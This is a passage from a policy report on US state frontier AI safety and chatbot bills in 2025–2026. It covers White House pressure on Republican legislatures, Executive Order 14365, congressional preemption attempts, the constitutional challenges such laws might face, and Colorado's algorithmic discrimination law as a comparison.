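The failure of Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, also suggests that HB 286 might have failed anyway. HB 438 was a child-safety bill that regulated companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. It had the leaders' support, and Cullimore, the majority leader, sponsored it in the Senate. The House passed it 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). There is no report that the White House opposed it. Since the Senate rejected a bill that Cullimore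 sponsored, it could easily have rejected HB 286, which was broader and which he doubted.

Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety campaigner, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* that the White House memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" HB 286. White House pressure probably kept the bill from a House vote, since the committee had backed it unanimously and the session had a month left. But Utah might not have passed a frontier safety law even without that pressure.

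### Chatbot rules replace frontier rules in Tennessee and Nebraska

The evidence from Tennessee is much clearer because the sponsor publicly described the White House's role. State Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 and its House version, sponsored by Representative Jason Zachary, would have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks and for protecting children. In March, three House panels approved the House version with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026).

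On April 7, Yager told a Senate committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House". He said a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill. He said the amended bill covered only chatbots and did not regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer". His remarks appear in Axios' *Scoop* on White House pressure in Tennessee and Nebraska.

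How much of the frontier part survived is less certain. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes amendments that narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, which suggests some duties concerning that risk remained. StateScoop could not establish which amendments the White House had proposed. Yager is a better authority than StateScoop on what his amendment was meant to do, but he had a reason to make the bill sound as modest as possible.

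The bill failed even after the changes were accepted. The Senate sent it back to committee on April 15. The House passed its version 94 to 0 the next day, but the Senate did not pass it, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24. White House pressure therefore explains why the bill became narrower, but its defeat must have a further cause, which nobody has explained publicly.

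In February, administration officials had called Utah's bill unfixable, but on the Tennessee call in April they proposed edits to a bill that combined the same two subjects. This suggests that they objected to duties that applied to companies because they built frontier models, and would let a Republican state regulate chatbots if it dropped those duties.

In Nebraska, State Senator Tanya Storer began with a bill at least as ambitious as Fiefia's. It set the same computing and revenue thresholds, required safety plans and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers. It would also have let the attorney general revise the definition of a frontier model each year without a new law, a power similar to one that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. Nobody testified against the bill at a hearing on February 9, and the attorney general's office supported it, according to the Nebraska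 Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

Ten days later Storer made it her priority bill, a designation that improves a bill's chance of debate. But on March 24 the committee filed an amendment that replaced her entire text with a chatbot bill by another senator, Dave Murman. All seven committee members present voted to advance the amended bill. It lapsed on April 17 without becoming law, as LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) records.

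The evidence that the White House influenced Nebraska's bill comes from unnamed sources, who told Axios that officials had pressed lawmakers there for changes. Storer did not respond to Axios, and its report does not date the conversations, so it is unclear whether they took place before the committee rewrote her bill.

The timing is also consistent with industry influence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote to Storer opposing the original bill on March 18, six days before the amendment (CCIA 2026). But a trade group probably would not have chosen the replacement. Murman's text required companies with humanlike chatbots to put users' wellbeing above profit, barred minors from humanlike features, and let individuals sue for up to $10,000 per incident or their actual damages, whichever was greater. The amendment made the bill narrower but in some ways harsher, which fits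 an objection to frontier rules in particular better than a general wish to spare technology companies.

Nebraska did enact a different chatbot law, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor approved on April 14. Its chatbot provisions came from a bill by Senator Eliot Bostar, the only one of these chatbot proposals to become law in the three states. Google, a large developer, had testified for Bostar's bill, as had a state technology group and Omaha's chamber of commerce, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). Storer, meanwhile, proposed a study of how state and federal legislation deals with AI's risks to public safety.

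### Michigan's bill without a White House intervention

Representative Sarah Lightner introduced Michigan's HB 4668 on June 24, 2025, nearly six months before Trump's order against state AI laws. The bill mainly covered companies that spent more than $100 million a year developing large general models. It would have required them to publish and follow protocols against critical harm, defined as more than 100 casualties or over $1 billion in economic damage. It would also have protected whistleblowers and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation.

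Lightner, a Republican, also included third-party audits in the bill, one of the strictest parts of frontier safety policy. New York's Democratic legislators had dropped their own audit requirement before passing RAISE twelve days earlier.

Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described HB 4668 as having support from both parties but poor prospects. A committee reported the bill favourably on September 11, 2025, and a week later it was on its way to another committee (LegiPlex, 2025). It was still in committee in March 2026 (LegiList, *HB 4668*, 2025).

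Michigan was only partly Republican-led, since Democrats controlled the Senate and the governorship, but the bill stalled in the Republican-controlled House. That counts against the partisan-turnover explanation and fits the simpler idea that Republican legislatures tend not to pass frontier safety laws, whether or not federal officials urge them against it.

The case is not completely free of federal influence, because the White House threatened state funding a month after Lightner introduced the bill. At a hearing described in MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, Democratic representative Kelly Breen asked whether the bill might conflict with federal policy, given the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation. Legislators could consider the president's position without hearing from his staff.

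The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, also opposed Lightner's proposals, predicting that they would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. Michigan's case shows that a frontier bill with a Republican sponsor could stall without the kind of intervention seen in Utah and Tennessee, but one stalled bill isn't enough to determine which of these influences mattered most.

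### The letter from Republican legislators

On March 3, 2026, three days before Utah's session ended, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states sent a letter asking Trump to stop opposing state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the nonprofit that published the letter, also organised it, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026).

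The signers praised Trump's AI Action Plan but objected to officials who pressed lawmakers to abandon bills "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs", a clear reference to frontier safety. Most of the specific harms they listed concerned other issues, including deepfakes, manipulative design and the rapid construction of data centres. Their main argument was that conservatives have long defended the right of states to make their own laws.

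The list of signers suggests that the legislators closest to the dispute were cautious. Thirteen of the 51 signers came from Ohio, but only two each came from Utah and Tennessee. Paul Cutler, who had voted for HB 286 in committee, signed the letter, but Fiefia, McKell, Yager and Zachary did not. No legislator from Nebraska or Michigan signed. The sponsors may have thought a public protest would make their negotiations harder. The signers were a small minority of the country's roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators, so the letter shows that dissent existed but not that it was common.

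The White House did not directly respond when Axios asked about the letter. When Axios later asked about Tennessee and Nebraska, an official said the administration wanted to work with partners towards "a comprehensive AI framework that serves all Americans". Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported the same position in March, adding that White House officials supported protections for children and against deepfakes but thought the rules should ultimately come from Washington.

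Wanting a single national framework is reasonable, but it doesn't explain well why the administration called HB 286 unfixable. Fiefia had copied most of his bill from a law that large developers already had to follow, and Utah could have accepted an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Model Republic points out that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had praised Governor Hochul for moving New York's bill closer to California's. If the problem were inconsistent rules, another state with similar rules should have been only a minor concern. The administration seems to have objected to states imposing any duties on frontier developers.

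Some Republicans were unwilling to wait for Congress. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who has sponsored AI legislation, said she was only "mildly interested" in federal plans because they took too long. Fiefia said that Congress was gridlocked, and that Utah saw an opportunity to act, "especially as it relates to child safety". Both comments appear in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

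### Short sessions, reluctant leaders and industry lobbying

Lack of time explains little about why HB 286 failed in Utah. The legislature meets for less than seven weeks a year, but the House took Fiefia's chatbot bill from committee approval to passage in eight days and could have done the same with HB 286 after the hold. Lack of time is a more plausible cause in Tennessee, where the White House's call came less than three weeks before the bill died and the Senate still had to deal with a rewritten text.

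The reluctance of legislative leaders is a stronger alternative explanation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, argues that sponsors believe in their bills, but that governors and speakers who occupy "a choke point in politics" are easily intimidated. Florida seems to fit his description, since House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring up a broad AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported and the state Senate had passed.

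But Perez said that he shared the White House's view, so the White House didn't need to intimidate him. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican sponsor of a Texas AI law passed in 2025, likewise told Bloomberg Government that it was more effective to ban specific unwanted uses than to legislate about "what AI could theoretically do". That objection applies to most frontier safety policy, and a legislator can hold it without prompting from Washington. Cullimore's comments in January, before the memo, show a similar view in Utah.

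Industry groups opposed all three of the 2026 bills, as they had in California and New York. Unlike in those states, lobbyists in the Republican-led states could use the federal government in their arguments. The day before Yager announced his amendment, NetChoice (2026) told Tennessee senators that SB 2171 put the state on "a collision course with federal AI policy" and warned that the Justice Department might challenge the law in court.

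Lobbying and White House pressure are hard to separate because each made the other more persuasive. Tennessee is the only state where a named participant attributed a specific change to the White House. In Utah, the order of events and the leaders' statements make White House influence likely. Nebraska's changes could have come from the White House, the industry or the committee.

The bills had four sponsors in four states, but they were also not fully independent of one another. Staff of the Secure AI Project presented or testified on frontier legislation in all four states. The bills therefore partly reflect one organisation's success in finding Republicans willing to sponsor them, though this doesn't make the sponsors' support insincere.

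### Child safety as the source of support

Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska considered bills that combined frontier safety with child protection. Trump's December order exempted child-safety laws from its plan for federal preemption, so the combination had legal as well as political appeal. Combining the two also makes the unanimous votes hard to interpret, because a legislator who voted yes may have cared about only one part of the bill.

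In Utah, the child-safety half of HB 286 dominated the debate. KUER reported that the bill was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide and whose family is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Most people who spoke for the bill in committee came from parents' and child-safety groups. Several of Storer's supporters in Nebraska also represented family, religious and youth organisations.

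Polls suggest that Utah voters cared about both halves of HB 286. In a January survey commissioned by two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, more than 90 percent supported every component of the bill, Deseret News reported. In a separate survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, more than 70 percent favoured major fines for AI companies whose products gave terrorists bomb-making instructions or interfered with the power grid.

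Legislators were less committed to the frontier provisions than to the chatbot provisions. After the White House objected to HB 286, Utah House leaders set it aside and advanced the chatbot bill. Yager accepted an amendment that he said limited his bill to chatbots, and Nebraska's committee removed the frontier duties. None of these legislatures held a floor vote to restore the dropped measures.

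Michigan's bill is the only one of the four without child-safety provisions, and by March 2026 it had not reached a vote of the full House. This is a single case from a state with divided government, but it fits the suspicion that Republican legislators would have supported frontier safety rules much less without child-safety provisions.

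## Federal action against state AI laws

The calls to legislators in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska were the informal part of a federal campaign against state AI laws. Republicans in Congress twice tried to ban such laws in 2025, first in a budget bill and then in the annual defence bill. After both attempts failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 he asked Congress for legislation. None of these efforts had overridden a frontier safety law by early December 2026.

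### Two attempts in Congress

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models or automated decisions. It mainly exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy or that treated AI like any other technology. A requirement to document a model counted as regulation, so California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

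Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of its 100 votes. But each provision of a budget bill must have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws hardly meets that test, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. The Senate removed that version by 99 votes to 1.

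By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to carry the ban (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and few members like to oppose. Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". A defence bill can contain an outright ban because the budget rules don't apply to it, but it needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Scalise gave up on the idea in early December, and the final bill left the ban out.

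Both attempts failed in a Republican-controlled Congress. They were also the administration's strongest legal option, because Congress clearly has the power to override state laws on a product sold nationwide.

### What Executive Order 14365 told agencies to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after the defeat over the defence bill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directs agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress passes such a standard.

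| Part of the order | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Attorney General created it on January 9; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished on June 22 |
| Commerce notice cutting some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished on June 22 |
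| Review of other federal grants | None | No reported cut over a frontier safety law |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Could not fall due without the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Four-page framework on March 20 |

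The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Attorney General's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), puts the Attorney General or a designee in charge and draws members from the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, among others. It lists three grounds for a lawsuit: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

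The Commerce Department's list had to include, at a minimum, any law that requires models to "alter their truthful outputs", which is how the administration describes rules against algorithmic discrimination. It also had to include any law that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution, especially the First Amendment. Frontier safety laws could be challenged on the second ground because they consist largely of requirements to publish and report information.

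The threat to broadband money applies only to "non-deployment funds", the money left over in a large federal programme for internet connections after states have paid for building networks. The part on other grants could reach further, because agencies are to consider making a state promise not to enforce a disputed AI law while it receives the grant. California could then have kept SB 53 on the books while agreeing not to enforce it.

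The order's exemptions limit only the recommendation to Congress, which may not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. Frontier safety is not exempt. The order is often described as exempting child-safety laws, and ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law-firm note, says they are "explicitly carved out", but the text does not stop the task force from suing over one. The White House said it would not target such laws.

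The order also gave David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a direct role in every measure except the broadband notice. The task force, the Commerce Secretary, the heads of the FCC and FTC, and agencies reviewing their grants all had to consult the holder of his post. He was also to draft the recommendation to Congress with the president's science adviser. The evidence that the tech-right coalition shaped policy is therefore much stronger here than for the repeal of Biden's order, which Trump had promised before Sacks joined him.

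A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 singled out California's new disclosure law, plainly SB 53, as burdensome and based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order dropped that passage and, as the law firm Baker Botts noted, named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The administration thus chose not to name SB 53. It may have seen Colorado's law as the easier target, legally and politically.

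### Why an order cannot override a state law

Under the US Constitution, the federal law that overrides conflicting state law consists of the Constitution itself, treaties and statutes passed by Congress. Federal regulations can also override state law if Congress has given the agency issuing them power over the subject. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas set aside its own rules of criminal procedure, even to honour a treaty obligation.

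State AI laws therefore remained enforceable after December 11, as ZwillGen told its clients that month. The order's practical effect depends on courts, agencies and money, and each has limits.

Conflict with the president's policy is not a legal ground for a court to strike down a state law. The task force's argument that existing federal regulations preempt state laws is weak for frontier safety because hardly any federal regulations cover it. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the federal reporting duty that a state law might have contradicted.

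The FCC proceeding was meant to fill that gap with a federal disclosure standard. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as telephone, radio and cable, and it is doubtful that this covers AI developers' safety documents. The FTC has broader powers over deceptive business practices. In its proposed statement, the FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the commission can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place (EFF 2026). Even if the FTC is right, its theory would have little effect on SB 53, which doesn't require developers to change their models' answers.

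The president's power over grants is limited too, since Congress decides what federal money is for. Courts generally require that a grant condition was clear to the state when it accepted the money, and that the condition relates to the programme's purpose. Congress set up the broadband programme in 2021 to connect homes to the internet. The order tries to tie AI laws to that purpose by having the Commerce Department explain how inconsistent AI laws undermine broadband networks. That connection would be hard to show for a law about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

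### The argument from interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law on the matter, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A challenge to SB 53 could use it in three ways.

The government could argue that SB 53 discriminates against companies from other states. Courts usually strike down state laws that do this, but there is little sign that SB 53 does. It applies to developers based on computing power and revenue, wherever they are located, and many of those it covers have their headquarters in California.

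The federal government could argue that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, as Trump's order says of some state laws. A developer in Texas would have to write a safety framework because of a California statute. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it changes how companies behave elsewhere.

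The remaining test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law that treats local and outside companies alike still fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The government would need evidence of what compliance costs and how it impedes trade. Such evidence would be hard to find for SB 53, because the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily and New York and Illinois copied much of the law's text. The government would have a stronger case if a company could not obey two states' laws at once, for example because one required it to publish a document that the other required it to keep secret. Different reporting deadlines are only a minor burden, because a company can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest.

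Illinois's yearly audits are a heavier burden than anything in SB 53, but they apply only to large frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported them.

### The argument from free speech

The First Amendment is the more serious threat. It protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and courts normally apply a very demanding test to laws that compel speech. They are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, under the standard set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

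A challenger would have to persuade a court that a safety framework falls outside the lenient rule. It could argue that whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a disputed prediction, so a company describing how it assesses that risk must take a position in a public controversy. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states support this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies write reports on how their online services might expose children to harmful content.

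California has good answers. Both of those laws pushed companies to express views about other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns the hazards of a product, such as help with making a pathogen. The state doesn't tell a developer that its model is dangerous or set the threshold for danger. Incident reports are also much more factual than frameworks, and they go to a state office instead of the public. A court could therefore strike down the duty to publish a framework and leave the reporting duties in place. This would greatly weaken SB 53, because most of the state's power to penalise a developer comes from the developer's published promises.

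The federal government would probably need a company to bring this case, since the speech rights belong to the developer. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had already filed. Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom expects the department to have a harder time in cases it starts alone, and adds that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time (WLF 2026). Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI supported the stricter law in Illinois, so two of the most obvious plaintiffs would look odd challenging these laws. The compromises that weakened the state laws may thus have protected them from federal challenges.

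### Missed deadlines and lawsuits that did not come

The Commerce Department did not publish its list of onerous laws by March 11, 2026, although some websites state that it did. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on April 24 that neither the list nor the broadband notice had appeared, and the department did not respond to Axios' questions. Jung reported on June 22 that both were still missing. The law firm Proskauer also told employers during 2026 that the evaluation, if Commerce had carried it out at all, was not public. No reliable report shows that the department released it later in the year, but the last firm confirmation that it was missing is from June.

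Without the list, the Justice Department had no referrals from Commerce, no state could be listed as losing broadband money, and the countdown to the deadline for the FCC's proceeding never started. The task force could sue without a referral, but in March Baker Botts described the order as a sequence in which Commerce would first identify the laws to challenge.

The FTC released its proposal in July, almost four months late. It centred on Colorado regulations that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

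As of early December 2026, there is no report that the federal government has sued over SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, or withheld money because of them. A lawsuit against California would be hard to miss, but withheld money is easier to overlook because an agency can delay a grant without giving its reasons.

Levy's Associated Press story *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) found no sign of a federal lawsuit by mid-June, but it overlooked the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado two months earlier. The department was willing to use the order, but used it against a discrimination law.

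The laws' start dates explain only part of this restraint. RAISE and SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so lawsuits over them may still come. But SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law before it took effect. Axios suggested that the delays had a more ordinary cause, which was that agencies had been told to develop novel policies quickly and make them stand up in court.

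### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendation to Congress that the order had requested. The framework urges Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and to legislate on children, intellectual property and free speech. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It has no legal effect by itself, and only Congress could settle the question of preemption.

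Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft bill that would override conflicting state laws. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and have it help agencies develop voluntary practices. Jung thinks their proposal could override state laws by implication if federal agencies came to occupy the whole field.

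In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, the most important of the federal proposals for frontier safety. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically target AI model development. States could still regulate how companies distribute and use AI systems after release.

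This draft could weaken SB 53 far more than the executive order could. A framework for how a company assesses an unreleased model clearly concerns development. A requirement to report incidents involving a model already on sale looks more like regulation after release, so it might survive. Much would depend on how courts separated the two, and Anthropic asked that they read preemption narrowly and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

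The 2025 moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange for the state laws it would have blocked. The 2026 draft would replace some of the state rules it blocked with federal ones, but few people liked it. The House Democrats' commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and an AI safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Levy also reported criticism from prominent Republicans.

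In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that members were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). From January 2027, any federal law that overrides state AI laws will need Democrats' agreement.

### The administration's case for one standard

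Trump argues in his order that fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, particularly for startups. This is a reasonable concern. As a hypothetical example, if checking a product against one state's law cost $20,000, checking it against fifty states' laws would cost $1 million. That is 20 percent of revenue for a startup earning $5 million, but 0.02 percent for a company earning $5 billion. Rules intended to restrain the largest companies can therefore help them compete against smaller ones.

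The argument is much weaker for the frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and by late 2026 three states had frontier laws, all based on the same template. Startups are more likely to be burdened by laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to companies of any size.

The administration also says that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. Publishing a framework and reporting serious incidents will not delay a model by much, but a ban on release could. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained such a ban. It would have let one state's courts decide whether a company had taken an unreasonable risk in deploying a model, and their decision would have affected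 customers in the other 49 states. This is probably the best argument for federal control of frontier safety, but Hochul proposed dropping the ban two days before Trump signed his order, and the amended law doesn't contain it.

There is wide agreement that a national standard would be better than fifty state standards. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose Utah bill died after the White House declared it unfixable, told Bloomberg Government that he supports a national standard. The dispute is over what states may do in the meantime. Trump wanted to hold back state laws until Congress acted, which it had failed to do for years.

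### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks made his sharpest public attack on October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Replying on X to an essay about the dangers of AI by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, usually against its competitors. He said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, and accused it of using Democratic states such as California to bring in "woke AI" by the back door.

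Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He said the company had always preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not produced one. He also said that the law exempts smaller companies, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, which are among its most important customers.

Sacks was right that Anthropic had influence, since the state laws share the core of its proposal to legislators. But regulatory capture should burden a company's rivals more than the company itself, and SB 53 mainly burdens Anthropic and a few companies of similar size. A startup that grows past the revenue threshold would face duties that Anthropic already knows how to meet, which gives Anthropic a small advantage. The charge about woke AI doesn't fit SB 53, which has no rules on bias or ideology.

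Sacks had described California's law as part of a frenzy, but he later praised Hochul for moving RAISE closer to its text. He may have preferred one mild law in both states to a mild law in one and a strict law in the other, though his position is still awkward given his earlier criticism.

### Opposition from Republicans

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders in June 2025 to drop the moratorium. When Trump announced his order that December, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida correctly wrote that an executive order can't preempt state legislation and that only Congress can. He also objected that Congress had tried to stop states from making rules without offering any of its own.

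Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, dismissed the order as unenforceable after two failures in Congress and complained that its tech industry backers were turning Trump's voters against him. His prediction has held up well for frontier AI laws, but less well for Colorado's AI law.

Among these critics, the governors were defending their states' powers and child-safety laws, while Bannon distrusts the technology industry. Few of them had spoken up for safety frameworks in particular, but their opposition deprived the administration of the votes it needed for preemption and so protected SB 53.

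### Intent and effect

The administration wanted to stop states from regulating frontier developers. It supported a moratorium that would have made SB 53 unenforceable, criticised that law in a draft order, and told Utah's leaders that it categorically opposed a similar bill. But its formal actions targeted Colorado. Frontier safety laws were either a lower priority or harder to challenge, and the public record doesn't show which.

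Federal action had little effect on the Democratic-led states that passed frontier laws. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted the strictest of the three laws seven months after it. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring and had misled the public (California Attorney General's office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Whichever statutes the suit relies on, the federal threats did not deter the state from suing a frontier developer over safety. That month, WilmerHale advised AI companies to check that their voluntary commitments were consistent with their obligations under state law.

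State AI legislation in general also kept growing. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a trade association that had opposed several of the frontier bills, reported continued interest from both parties.

Threats can also discourage bills before the public hears of them, without a lawsuit. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that the threat to broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation. Virginia had a Democratic governor and legislature that year, so the pressure affected Democrats too. The missing list of onerous laws may have helped the administration there, since legislators who can't tell which laws count as onerous have a reason to avoid all of them.

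Still, the pattern mostly fits the partisan-turnover explanation. The coalition in Washington could stop bills in states where legislators wanted to stay on good terms with Trump. It could not undo laws elsewhere without Congress, where some Republicans had already helped defeat the moratorium.

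## State laws on algorithmic discrimination as a comparison

Colorado looks like an exception to that pattern. Democrats run the state, the Trump administration opposed its AI law in an executive order and then in court, and the legislature repealed the law in May 2026. But the law, Senate Bill 24-205, addressed algorithmic discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when automated decisions disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. If Democrats also retreated from these rules, and began before Trump returned to office, something besides federal partisanship contributed to the retreat.

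### What Colorado's 2024 law required

SB 205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. It required the developers that build these systems and the deployers that use them, including employers, banks and hospitals, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A company that took certain steps would gain a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care, though the state could try to prove otherwise (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

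Developers had to document their systems for deployers, publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination, and report newly discovered risks to the Attorney General within 90 days. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. They also had to tell people when a system helped make an important decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible.

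The House passed the bill 41 to 22, with about six Democrats joining most Republicans against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The final Senate vote was 28 to 7. Six of the noes were Republicans, and Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* lists 12 Republican senators, so half of them voted for it.

### Two years of attempts to weaken the law

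Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed SB 205 "with reservations" on May 17, 2024, almost six months before the presidential election. He complained of a "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could deter innovation and competition. His administration had wanted a task force instead of a law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged him to veto the bill.

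Within a month of signing the law, Polis joined Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, in promising to revise it. The three Democrats cited the technology industry's concerns, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). They proposed to cover fewer systems, reduce requirements for small companies that use AI but don't develop it, and have the Attorney General investigate discrimination after the fact instead of requiring disclosures in advance.

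Rodriguez tried to fix the law in 2025 but abandoned his bill in May because few of the groups involved supported it. Hours later, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats, including US Senator Michael Bennet, asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027, according to the Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025). In August, Polis called a special session. Lawmakers announced a deal, but lobbyists defeated it within half a day. The legislature then delayed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House vote was 48 to 14, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025).

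That October, Polis convened a working group of business, education, labour and consumer representatives, which met in private. On March 17, 2026, he announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reported the same day that the draft removed the audit requirements and focused on notices to consumers.

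### The lawsuit and the repeal

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, three weeks after the working group published its draft. It argued that SB 205 violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to change its Grok model's output to match Colorado's view of fairness. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes a second argument, that the law regulated business outside Colorado because it applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

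The Justice Department announced on April 24 that it had moved to join the case. Its main argument, unlike xAI's, was that SB 205 violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the law told companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (Justice Department, 2026). A department official accused states like Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department, 2026).

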